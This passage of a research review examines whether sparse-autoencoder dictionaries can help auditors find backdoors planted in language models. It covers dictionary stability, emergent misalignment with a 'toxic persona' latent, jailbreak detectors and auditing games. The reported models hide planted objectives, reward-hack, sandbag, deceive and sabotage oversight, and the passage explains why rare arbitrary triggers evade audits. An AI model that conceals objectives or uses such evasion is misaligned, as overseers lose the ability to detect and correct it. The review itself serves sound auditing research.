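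*Position*, which argues that researchers should routinely report consistency between runs, is more optimistic about large dictionaries. It gives an average similarity of 0.80 between paired latents for TopK SAEs on language-model activations when the design is well chosen. This average can't be compared directly with the 30% and 42% that passed a threshold, because many pairs could fail the threshold even when the average is 0.80.

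The refusal experiment used the older, more consistent type of SAE, so its result is less likely to be due to luck. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared SAE types on GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They called a latent stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. In the older type, with about 60 active latents per token, 81% were stable and 0.3% were unstable. In TopK SAEs with 64 active latents, 52% were stable and 10% were unstable. However, the older type reconstructed activations less accurately, so a dictionary that reliably contains the same latents may still be a worse account of the activations.

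### Changing the text changes more than changing the seed

A fair test of the effect of text needs to compare SAEs across different text and across different seeds, all on the same model. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, a LessWrong post, reports on 73 SAEs trained on GPT-2 small that vary in text, seed, dictionary size, sparsity and SAE type. It compares decoder directions and counts a latent as matched if its similarity to the closest latent in the other dictionary passes a threshold.

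When two dictionaries of 12,288 latents were trained on the same text with different seeds, about 55% of latents matched. Using different collections of web text roughly halved that rate, to 29% for the Pile and RedPajama and 24% for another pair. When one of the two texts was TinyStories, a set of synthetic children's stories, between 6% and 15% of latents matched.

A wider dictionary mostly kept what a narrower one had learned and added to it, whereas training on different text replaced much of it. When the author compared dictionaries trained on the same text, 89% of the latents in one with 3,072 latents had a match in one with 12,288.

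The match rates suggest that the text matters more than the random seed, but they are rough. The seed comparison used only two seeds, and all the results come from one small model. Several latents in one dictionary could match the same latent in the other, so the rates are probably too high, as the author acknowledges.

The training text also affects how closely dictionaries trained from different seeds agree. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) trained dictionaries from two seeds on each of several datasets and reports better agreement when the model wrote the text. Some of the seemingly random variation between dictionaries may therefore come from text that is unfamiliar to the model.

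A low match rate doesn't show how much a dictionary missed. A dictionary trained on the children's stories is unlikely to include a latent for court citations, because the stories contain none. But it might also divide the concepts shared by both texts differently, which would lower the match rate too. The refusal experiment is stronger on this point because it tested whether one particular feature was present.

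Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether SAE latents reflect only the text by training SAEs with the same procedure on GPT-2 and on a copy with random parameters. A large share of the trained model's latents reappeared from one seed to another, but few of the random model's did. Latents that recur across seeds therefore depend a good deal on what the model has learned. Machine-written descriptions of the random model's latents could still score highly, so these scores did not reveal the difference.

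### What the unstable latents represent

Gerasimov and colleagues wanted to know whether a latent that fails to reappear is really absent from the other dictionaries. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on the activations of one GPT-2 layer. Each run used a different seed but the same billion tokens in the same order. On average, a latent had a counterpart in about three quarters of the other runs. Most latents recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none.

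The directions of the unstable latents spread over the equivalent of 59% to 65% of the space's dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. The region the unstable latents covered was largely the same from one seed to the next, although their individual directions changed. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that the SAEs often find the same region but divide it up differently.

They showed how this could happen with artificial activations made from 100 known features in a space of 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features had directions spread through the whole space, and the other twenty all lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the eighty almost perfectly. They did much worse on the twenty, and a latent for one of these reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time. Many other sets of directions in that plane can rebuild the activations about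 as well as the original twenty, so each run learns a different set.

If this explanation is right, the activations rebuilt by a second dictionary still contain the information, spread over latents that point in other directions. That is only slightly better for an auditor than a missing feature, because she reads latents one at a time, and the one she needs may have a clear label in one dictionary and no equivalent in the next. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that they have shown a mechanism that can produce unstable latents but have not proved that it produces all of them.

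The unstable latents tended to respond to surface patterns, such as word fragments, capitalization and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their machine-written descriptions and 11% of those for stable latents. The unstable latents resemble the features an auditor would want for the coding assistant, since a trigger phrase is also a surface pattern, although a longer and much rarer one.

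Gerasimov and colleagues switched off either a set of stable latents or four times as many unstable ones, because unstable latents are active less often. Removing the unstable latents did little harm, while removing the stable ones damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more. This does not mean an auditor can ignore the unstable latents, because a latent for the trigger phrase would also have almost no effect on an average over ordinary text.

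Rarity only partly explains instability. In GPT-2, stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequently active latents tended to appear in all nine of their SAEs and the least frequently active in only one, but many unshared latents were active more often than shared ones.

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three TopK SAEs with different seeds on a small Pythia model and tried to predict, from measurements of one SAE, which of its latents would recur in the other two. They scored each measurement by how often it ranked a randomly chosen stable latent above an unstable one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. Activation frequency alone scored 0.61. A latent's average strength when active scored 0.78. The loss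 in reconstruction quality from switching the latent off, measured only on the tokens where it was active, scored 0.80.

This fits the earlier argument that a feature's strength matters as well as its frequency. For the coding assistant, it suggests that the chance that the dictionary learns a latent for the trigger phrase depends partly on how strongly the model reacts to the phrase.

The best single predictor, at 0.82, was how close a latent's direction was to its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. Lim and colleagues had expected isolated directions to be the reproducible ones and found the opposite. To check that this wasn't an accident of geometry, they looked at which tokens activated the latents. Stable latents in crowded regions were active on the same tokens as their counterparts in the other SAEs, while each latent's second-best match was not. They suggest that crowded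 regions may represent important concepts for which every run learns many latents, and that isolated latents may arise by chance from a run's starting point. A latent for an arbitrary phrase unrelated to anything else the model has learned might well be isolated, and so less likely to appear in a single training run, though nobody has tested this for planted phrases.

None of these experiments covers the low frequencies that matter most for safety. Lim and colleagues excluded any latent active fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or about once in 13,000. The unstable latents in GPT-2 were active about once in 550 tokens on average. Templeton and colleagues' largest Sonnet dictionary had latents for concepts roughly a thousand times rarer than Lim and colleagues' cutoff, and the one-in-a-billion phrase is rarer still.

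### More text from the same source

Dictionaries could also differ because they were all trained on too little text. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained four types of SAE on three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. They trained each SAE on 5, 25, 50 or 500 million tokens from the same web collection, then compared the smaller runs with the 500-million-token run.

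The small runs were nearly as good as the reference on most measures of usefulness. Reconstruction was only modestly worse at 5 million tokens and generally very close at 25 or 50 million. The amount of text hardly changed how accurately a single latent could predict a labeled concept. Descriptions of latents were sometimes more accurate after less training.

The individual latents converged much more slowly. Ghosh and colleagues used Paulo and Belrose's pairing method on Gemma 2 2B. They measured how often the encoder's and decoder's pairings picked the same counterpart in the reference dictionary, and how often they did so with both similarities above 0.7. BatchTopK in the table is a variant of TopK that limits the average number of active latents over a batch of tokens.

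| Type of SAE | Training tokens | Same counterpart | Also passes 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on strengths | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| Penalty on strengths | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| Penalty on strengths | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

A latent can respond to something quite different from its counterpart when their similarity is below 0.7. In one pair of moderate similarity, the 5-million-token latent responded to medical topics such as cancer, while its counterpart in the reference responded to mathematical expressions and code. An auditor therefore cannot use reconstruction quality to judge whether the latents have settled, because it can appear to have converged while their labels would still change with more text.

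The main comparison doesn't include how well two 500-million-token runs with different seeds match each other, which makes 29% harder to interpret. If they matched on only 40% of latents, 29% at a tenth of the text would be close to the best possible result, but if they matched on 90%, the small run would be far from finished. The runs in the main comparison also probably shared a starting point, which would raise the match rates. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list have the same position in both dictionaries (latents 2782 and 1507), which independent starting points would almost never produce in dictionaries of at least 16,000 latents. Paulo and Belrose raised a similar concern about the Gemma Scope dictionaries, which they learned all began from the same seed.

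It is also unclear whether the runs differed only in the amount of text. Ghosh and colleagues say they kept the number of training steps the same and used each activation once. At their stated batch size of 2,048 activations, 5 million tokens last about 2,400 steps and 500 million last about 244,000, so the two statements can't both be true. If the small runs had fewer steps, some of the improvement attributed to more text came from longer training.

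Lim and colleagues compared three seeds, though on a smaller model, keeping the text and its order fixed. They measured stability after 50 million tokens and at five later points up to a billion. The stable share rose from 15% to 76%, excluding rarely active latents and those that recurred in only one of the other two SAEs. Across the whole dictionary, 64% of latents were stable after a billion tokens when 64 latents were active per token, and 56% when 128 were. With 256 active latents the share was only 3%, partly because most of the dictionary was rarely or never active. Much of the disagreement between short runs therefore comes from unfinished training, but some of it seems to be permanent. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained for up to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents leveled off at about 8%.

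Ghosh and colleagues also proved a theorem about when a smaller sample should lead to the same dictionary. Suppose that one SAE trains on *N* activations and another on a randomly chosen fraction *q* of them. The distance between their dictionaries is the smallest one obtainable by reordering the latents of one SAE to match the other's:

$$d_D(\theta,\theta') = \min_{P}\,\big\|D(\theta) - D(\theta')P\big\|_F$$

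Here *D* is the matrix of dictionary directions, each scaled to length 1, *P* is a reordering, and the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared differences. For any fixed *q* above zero, the theorem shows that this distance tends to zero as *N* grows, and that the same holds for the encoder's vectors. The proof relies on four conditions.

1. Both runs aim at the same average loss over the same distribution of activations, with the same settings.
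2. With enough data, the loss on each sample approaches that average.
3. Training comes close to the best possible solution for its sample.
4. Only one set of feature directions achieves the lowest average loss, apart from the order of the latents.

The experiments with seeds suggest that real SAEs fail condition 3, condition 4 or both. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to training getting stuck in many different solutions, which would violate condition 3. For the plane in Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial data, many sets of directions do about equally well, which comes close to violating condition 4.

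The refusal experiment does not meet Condition 1. One SAE was trained on web pages and the other on chat logs, which are different distributions, so they minimized different average losses. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect them to converge, however much text each one has. More web text would have made the web-text dictionary more like other web-text dictionaries.

Even when all four of the theorem's conditions hold, two SAEs can miss the same concept. If the coding assistant's phrase is too rare to get its own latent in a dictionary of that size, the dictionary with the lowest average loss leaves it out, and both SAEs converge to dictionaries that lack it. By comparing dictionaries trained on the same text, an auditor can learn which latents to distrust but cannot find a concept that all of them miss.

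Random sampling preserves the proportions of the original text, so Ghosh and colleagues also tried choosing activations for diversity. Farthest-point sampling repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen, so it takes fewer near-duplicates of common activations and more unusual ones. When they kept 1% of the activations this way, the chosen activation vectors were on average 29% longer than those in the full stream. When they kept 10%, the vectors were 19% longer. Random sampling left the average length unchanged.

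Random sampling gave better reconstruction and did better on most tests that change a model's behavior through its latents. Diversity sampling gave latents with more accurate descriptions in 79% of comparisons. Neither set of measures was designed to show whether diversity sampling helps with rare concepts, which an auditor would most like to know. It seems plausible that it does, because the method gives unusual activations more weight than their frequency would. But an activation can be unusually long without representing a rare concept, and a rare phrase might produce an activation of ordinary length. Farthest-point sampling also chooses only among activations the text has already produced, so it cannot add phrases missing from the text.

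## Transfer tests: whether learned features respond to inputs unlike their training text

A dictionary may not need any examples of the trigger phrase if the model processes the phrase through a concept that ordinary text already covers. Suppose the phrase works by making the coding assistant treat its user as an enemy. Novels and news reports describe people sabotaging their enemies, so training could produce a latent for sabotage. That latent might be active when someone types the phrase, even though no training document contained the phrase. In their study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues express a similar hope that a dictionary whose training text includes abstract discussion of safety concerns might also catch specific instances.

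This abstraction reply would remove the problem of rarity, because only the frequency of the general concept would matter. In the largest Sonnet dictionary, a concept had about an even chance of getting a latent if it appeared once in 12 million tokens, and people write about deception and sabotage far more often than that. But the reply works only if four things are true together:

1. The model uses the general concept when it processes the dangerous input, and not some separate mechanism specific to that input.
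2. The general concept is frequent enough, and strong enough, in the dictionary's training text to get a latent.
3. That latent is active on the dangerous input, even though the activations there may be unlike any in the training text.
4. An auditor can tell from ordinary examples what the latent does in the dangerous case.

No single experiment tests all four, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

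### Languages, images and levels of abstraction

Sonnet can process images, but Templeton and colleagues trained its dictionaries only on text. Images were therefore an unusually clean test of whether latents are active on inputs unlike their training text, and several latents were active on them. The latent for unsafe code was active on pictures of people getting around security measures. The latent for backdoors in code was active on pictures of hidden cameras, advertisements for software that secretly records keystrokes, and jewelry with a USB drive concealed inside. The pixels of a hidden camera don't resemble a paragraph about backdoors, so Sonnet itself must represent the two in a similar direction.

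The latents also carried over between languages. The researchers took the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in six languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek, and deleted any English in parentheses. The latent for the bridge had the highest average strength of any latent in every language. More important for safety, the unsafe-code latent responded both to discussions of security vulnerabilities and to programs that contained them. Discussions of a danger are usually much easier to find than instances of it, so an auditor could train a dictionary on the discussions and hope to catch the instances.

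These examples were new to the dictionary but not to Sonnet, which had learned to handle images and foreign languages. That doesn't weaken the evidence much, since a model with a planted trigger has also learned to handle its trigger. A bigger problem is that the researchers chose latents that transferred well. Some latents were active on many pictures regardless of content, and the bridge latent ranked first for a photograph of the bridge only after the researchers filtered those out by comparing with an unrelated picture.

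Other latents, for elements of Python syntax, were partly active on Java, a related programming language, but not on more distant ones such as Haskell. The error latent described earlier was the only concrete example Templeton and colleagues had found of a code latent that spans many programming languages. In Anthropic's follow-up test, the brain science latent was inactive on most passages that were clearly about neuroscience. A latent can therefore be active on unfamiliar kinds of input but inactive on clear English examples of its concept.

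Other studies of transfer across languages have had mixed results. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) review a study in which latents useful for detecting questions about biological weapons also worked in other languages in some settings. They point out that the task depends mostly on vocabulary, and that formatting differences alone between the texts used to train the model, the SAE and the detector could degrade the results. A second study they review compared latents with ordinary probes across languages and did not clearly establish which was better.

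### Villains in ordinary text

The best evidence for the abstraction reply comes from emergent misalignment. Researchers had found that training OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code could make it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, found the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, car repair and other subjects. For example, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

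Wang and colleagues then looked for the cause with a dictionary of 2.1 million latents. They had trained it on the base version of GPT-4o, using 136 billion tokens of documents like those in the model's own training data, but applied it to the chat versions. They ran 44 prompts known to elicit malicious answers through the model before and after the harmful training, and ranked the latents by how much their average strength increased. They then strengthened each of the top 1,000 in the original GPT-4o and kept the ten that caused the most misbehavior.

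They called the most powerful one the toxic persona latent. Among ordinary documents, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chatbot logs, it was strongly active on jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, especially those that ask the model to play a character. Raising it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and lowering it suppressed the malice in the retrained models. Among the bad-advice and code models in the main experiments, its increase in activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

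Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many characters from its original training text, including bad ones, and that training on bad advice strengthened the bad characters because they make bad advice more likely. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found a similar pattern in four openly available models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Raising a single latent produced malicious answers in up to 62% of cases. When they searched a million web documents for the text most responsible for these latents, they found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. The general concept was common in ordinary text, where a dictionary could learn it, and it was active in models whose misbehavior the dictionary's training text had not described.

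The toxic persona latent also became more active before the model gave malicious answers to the test prompts. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 answers, each with a different share of incorrect ones. Malicious answers to the 44 prompts appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was incorrect. The latent was already substantially more active on those prompts when only 5% was incorrect and the score for malicious answers was still 0%.

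That doesn't establish that the model trained on 5% bad data was dangerous, since nobody showed it misbehaving on any input. Wang and colleagues had also picked the latent because it rises in misaligned models, so its perfect separation of such models is weaker evidence than it seems. A version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding problems provided a fairer test. It scored 0% on the 44 prompts, but the latent was more active than in the comparison model, and in separate tests the cheating model was more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

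The toxic persona latent does not identify every misaligned model. Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on answers and programs written by people. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, often garbled ones, while the latent was not very active. An auditor who relied on it would have missed those models, but a tester reading their answers would have noticed the problem.

The label would also have been little help in advance. Wang and colleagues summarize the latent's ordinary examples as "toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships". The documents that activate it most strongly include a transcript of captured German airmen joking about their raids and an article about an award for sexist remarks. These examples give little reason to expect that the latent would become active after training on bad car-repair advice. Wang and colleagues found it by comparing two versions of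 a model on prompts already known to provoke the misbehavior, which is why they call their study a relatively straightforward audit.

Wang and colleagues did repeat the ranking without those prompts, using only the harmful training data. The toxic persona latent and three related ones for sarcasm were among the 100 latents whose activation rose most. An auditor can read 100 labels, so this is a promising way to find unexpected changes. However, it requires access to the harmful training data, and they did not test whether the later step of identifying which latents cause harm would work without the prompts.

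### Old latents in new roles

A dictionary trained on a base model and ordinary documents seems to work well on chat models. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six models with up to 9 billion parameters. The researchers trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on each base model, using 2 billion tokens of general text. The share of variation the SAEs failed to reconstruct increased by about 5% when the researchers replaced that text with chat logs, and by another 2% to 3% when they also replaced the base model with the chat model. SAEs trained directly on the chat models did about 9% better.

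One explanation would be that chat training hardly changes a model's activations. To test this, Galichin and colleagues ran the same text through the base and chat versions and selected the 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer, whose activations clearly differed (cosine similarity below 0.9). On these tokens, the error in rebuilding the chat model's activation was 30% to 70% as large as the difference between the two models' activations, so the dictionary had captured part of what chat training changed. But the latents active in the two models overlapped by only 10% to 50%. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active rather than creating new ones.

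They then tested drift on refusal, using the base dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. They ran harmful and harmless instructions through the base model and selected the 64 latents most specific to the harmful ones, then did the same with the chat model. Only five latents appeared in both sets. They combined each set into a single direction and removed it from the chat model's activations. Removing the direction built from the chat model's latents reduced the share of harmful instructions that got a safe reply from 100% to about 10%, as low as when they removed the refusal direction itself. Removing the direction built from the base model's latents left about 70% of the replies safe.

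This is mixed evidence for the abstraction reply. The dictionary was trained without chat logs or a chat model, yet it contained latents that control a behavior the base model lacks. However, the behavior was spread across many latents. The best single latent had a cosine of only 0.10 with the refusal direction, and all 64 together reached 0.51, which accounts for about a quarter of the direction's squared length. Similarly, in the refusal experiment on chat and web text, a dictionary trained without chat text needed dozens of latents to do what one latent did in a dictionary trained with it.

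Discouragingly, the latents' roles had changed. An auditor who chose latents by studying the base model, on which the dictionary was trained, would have picked almost entirely different ones, and those barely affected refusal. Finding the right ones required running harmful instructions through the chat model. This is easy for refusal because people know what a harmful instruction looks like, but she cannot do the same for the coding assistant unless she has the phrase.

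### Detectors tested on unfamiliar inputs

In the persona and drift studies, researchers looked for latents on the kind of input they cared about. A stricter test is to build a detector from one kind of dangerous input and try it on another. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published informal notes on such a test. They used Gemma 2 9B, a chat model, and wanted to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt even when the user disguised it.

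SAEs were expected to do well on transfer tests. A dense probe uses every number in an activation, so it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts it learned from. A sparse probe uses only a few latents, so it should have to rely on the concepts that matter and therefore transfer better to new prompts.

The training prompts combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a collection made for safety testing, with harmless instructions from Alpaca, a general dataset. Jailbreaks disguised some of the harmful requests, for example by asking the model to play a part in a television show. Other prompts were harmless but were written to look harmful, for example by asking only how many words a dangerous request contained. The test used different datasets, two jailbreaks that the detectors had not encountered, and new kinds of harmless prompts that looked harmful, such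 as asking the model to repeat a request in capital letters. There were 4,046 training prompts and 3,850 test prompts.

The dense probe was scored by how often it ranked a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a harmless one. It got 1.0 on its training prompts and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A single latent did much worse and could not fit even the training prompts. With about 20 latents, the sparse probe did nearly as well as the dense one on new prompts similar to the training prompts but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

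The researchers suspected that the SAEs lacked chat-specific latents, since Google had trained them on the chat model's activations for ordinary documents presented as user messages. Fine-tuning the SAEs on real conversations closed only about half of the gap to the dense probe, so the mismatch between their training text and the model's real use was only part of the problem. Adding the probe's own training prompts to the fine-tuning text made no significant difference.

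To see whether the SAE had lost information or only spread it over many latents, the researchers trained a dense probe on the rebuilt activations. Its score was 0.002 lower than that of a probe on the real activations for new prompts of the same kind, and 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar prompts, it ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one about 5% of the time, while the original probe almost never did. Fine-tuning reduced this gap only to 0.039. An auditor who checked the dictionary only on familiar prompts would have concluded that almost nothing was missing.

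The dense probe's success is strong evidence that Gemma represents harmful intent in a way that generalizes to new jailbreaks. The abstraction reply requires this of the model, but it also requires the dictionary to capture that representation, which it did not. Smith and colleagues offer several possible explanations for the dictionary's failure. Harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts that the model represents separately, although the dense probe's success across datasets makes that somewhat surprising. The dictionary may lack some of the relevant directions. It may also contain latents for accidental differences between the datasets as readily as latents for harm, in which case restricting a probe to a few latents would not keep it from using the wrong ones. Smith and colleagues guess that several of these contribute.

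Dense probes do not solve the auditor's problem, because they need labeled examples of the danger. For the coding assistant, she would need prompts that contain the phrase. The comparison does, however, rule out the idea that a dictionary automatically preserves whatever general concepts the model uses. Smith and colleagues cite a separate study by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, in which dense probes also beat SAE latents at detecting deceptive behavior. After their own results and similar ones elsewhere, the DeepMind team decided to give SAE research lower priority.

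The latents did have one advantage, which is that the researchers could interpret them. An early version of the detector relied on a latent for question marks, which led the researchers to notice that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before comparing the methods. Without those corrections, the dense probe would presumably have learned to rely on the same differences, so the comparison understates how useful readable latents were in practice.

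Harmful intent may be an unusually easy concept for a dense probe. Heindrich and colleagues tested both dense probes and dictionary latents on answerability, whether the model has the information it needs to answer a question. They searched Gemma 2 dictionaries of 131,000 latents for the best ones, using 2,000 questions about short passages, some of them unanswerable from the passage. They then tried those latents on four other datasets. In one, the questions asked for the result of an equation with an undefined variable. In another, they asked the age of either a celebrity or a person with a made-up name.

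On new questions of the original kind, the best latents were right about 80% of the time and the dense probes about 90%. Results on the other datasets varied widely. Both methods did well on the equations, at least in the later of the two layers. A few latents did fairly well on the celebrity questions, where the dense probe did badly. The latents did badly on a set of yes-or-no questions. Combining several latents improved accuracy on the original questions but not on the other datasets.

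Since the dense probe also had trouble, Gemma may not have a single general feature for answerability. It may use one representation for facts missing from a passage and another for unknown people, in which case the abstraction reply fails however good the dictionary is. Similarly, the word "deception" could cover several unrelated mechanisms in a model.

Heindrich and colleagues also found that good latents for the other datasets did exist, even in the earlier layer where transfer was worst. The search on the original questions had missed these latents, and the researchers could find them only by searching again with examples from each new dataset. An auditor looking for a latent that is active in some unknown dangerous case would face the same difficulty but have no such examples to search with.

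### What unfamiliar input does to a dictionary

When an input is unlike anything in the training text, the active latents can be misleading. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 650 million tokens of simple children's stories without typos, trained SAEs on the same text, and then added typos to new stories. As the share of misspelled words rose to 100%, the number of different latents active in a story grew steadily, by nearly 30% in total. Typos also increased the number of active latents in Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model. Its accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when 5% of the words had typos.

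Suresh and colleagues interpret the extra latents as spurious concepts that the model infers from a confusing input. The model may instead represent a misspelled word in a direction for which the dictionary has no latent, so the SAE approximates that direction by combining other latents. In both cases, an auditor reading the labels would find concepts that have little to do with the text.

They turn this weakness into a detector. For each activation **x**, they calculate a score that increases when the dictionary rebuilds it badly or needs unusual latents to do so:

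$$F(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}{s} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here **x̂** is the rebuilt activation, *s* is the median reconstruction error on the training text, *f*ᵢ(**x**) is the strength of latent *i*, and *p*ᵢ is its activation frequency. With natural logarithms, a latent normally active on one token in 1,000 has a weight of about 7, and one active on one in a million has a weight of about 14. The paper reports that the method also flags successful jailbreaks as unfamiliar.

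This approach doesn't require a latent for the danger, so a gap in the dictionary could even help. It might well flag the coding assistant's phrase if the phrase were a random string of characters. It might miss an odd combination of ordinary words in a file header, because each word could produce a fairly normal activation. Innocent typos also raise the score, so a reviewer would have to look at a great many messages that merely contain typos. And the approach can flag the phrase only after somebody has typed it. Older methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs have that limit too, and some of them need only the model's output probabilities, not a dictionary.

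### Finding a capacity without finding its trigger

Suppose the abstraction reply holds completely for the coding assistant. The dictionary has an accurately labeled latent for deception, learned from ordinary text, that is active whenever the assistant deliberately inserts a security hole. Templeton and colleagues found latents in Sonnet for deception, betrayal, and hiding one's strength while waiting for the right moment. When they raised the unsafe-code latent to five times its maximum, Sonnet wrote a program that copies data past the end of its allotted memory, a classic security flaw, instead of the sound program it would normally write.

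The same assistant without the planted trigger would have the same latent, with much the same examples and label. Only the connection from the trigger phrase to the latent would differ. The abstraction reply can explain how a dictionary comes to contain the capacity for a behavior, but finding the trigger is a separate problem.

Abstraction is unlikely to help with an arbitrary trigger, because the person who plants one has good reason to choose a string that users never type and that is unrelated to anything else. But some triggers are general concepts. If the assistant inserted security holes whenever it judged that nobody was testing it, or that the user worked for a bank, the dictionary might well have a latent for that judgment. The auditor could raise latents one at a time while asking for programs, and look for one that makes the programs insecure.

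Such a search would be feasible. One 1,000-token request for each latent in Wang and colleagues' dictionary would use about 2 billion tokens, compared with the 30 billion needed to find a one-in-10-million phrase by sampling. But many latents would produce insecure code for reasons unrelated to a trigger. The toxic persona latent might, and so would any latent raised so far that the model became incoherent. Wang and colleagues limited how far they raised each latent for this reason. Raising one latent at a time would also probably not reveal a trigger that required two conditions together.

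The deception latent is more useful for monitoring the assistant in use, because the phrase then appears without anyone having to search for it, but false alarms are a problem. If the latent is also active in one ordinary session in 1,000, perhaps because users discuss fraud or ask for help with spy novels, 10 million sessions would produce 10,000 false alarms and one real alarm. Requiring the latent for insecure code to be active in the same session would remove many of the false alarms, but it would miss the real case if either latent were inactive.

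If the trigger came from a batch of fine-tuning data, a developer who trained the assistant can also look for the phrase there. She can run the batch through the model before and after the training, as Wang and colleagues did in the version of their method that used no test prompts, and find the examples on which latents for deception or insecure code rose most. The phrase would be common in those examples even if it is extremely rare everywhere else. An outside auditor usually has only the finished model, and the tests on models with planted behaviors address how often auditors can uncover a planted secret from that alone.

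## Tests on models with planted behaviors

An auditor who finds nothing wrong with a released model cannot tell whether the model is safe or her method failed. When researchers train a dangerous behavior into a model, they know the behavior is there and can count how often an audit misses it. They can also change one thing at a time, such as how often the behavior's trigger occurs in a dictionary's training text.

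### Audits by people and by AI agents

In an auditing game, people try to find a behavior that researchers have planted in a model, without being told what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). Marks and colleagues planted a reward-hacking objective, meaning that the model pursued high scores in ways its designers had not intended, and trained the model not to admit it. Three of four teams found the objective. In another game, access to models' outputs alone was not enough to identify the models that deliberately did badly on capability tests.

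These games show that an audit can succeed or fail, but four teams are too few to compare one tool with another, and a team that has learned the answer cannot play again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, a large open chat model, including flattery, a quiet preference for Russia's interests, and hostility to AI regulation. They planted the behavior in half of the models with example conversations and in the other half with invented documents that described the model as behaving that way. They then trained each model not to confess when asked, using either a milder or a stronger version of the training. The 14 behaviors, two planting methods, and two versions of this training gave 56 models.

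The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model under test and use one extra tool in each condition. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the planted behavior. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
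| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated behavioral tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

Sheshadri and colleagues report that SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The three best tools needed only the model's inputs and outputs. The five tools that use a model's internals, including SAEs, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. On the models with the stronger training against confession, these five tools did worse on average than chat alone.

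How the agent used the SAEs limited what they could reveal. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 50 general-purpose questions through each model, collected the 50 strongest latents at every token, and had a language model discard the tokens whose latents had no common theme. The agent therefore saw only latents that were active on those questions. One planted behavior was to give only praise to users who said they worked at Anthropic. No tool that used the model's internals helped the agent find it, plausibly because none of the questions came from such a user. When the agent had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users from Anthropic, and the agent found the behavior in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another.

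SAEs did help in one case. On one of the models hostile to AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE latents. The latents concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. The SAEs were public ones for Llama 3.3 70B, so this is some evidence for the abstraction reply, that latents for general concepts can reveal a specific behavior. But two of the input-output tools succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of the same model, and Sheshadri and colleagues chose this case as an example of a tool making a difference.

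Some failures came from the agent rather than the dictionary. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. One of its active latents represented the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and usually missed the behavior. A more capable auditor might do better with the same latents, so the benchmark may understate what a dictionary contains.

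Most of these behaviors are not rare. With chat alone, the agent found one of them, an excessive concern for animals, in 60 of 64 audits. The benchmark mainly tests whether an auditor can recognize a behavior that the model does not disclose when asked, which is a different problem from finding a phrase that almost nobody types.

### Adding triggered text to the dictionary's sample

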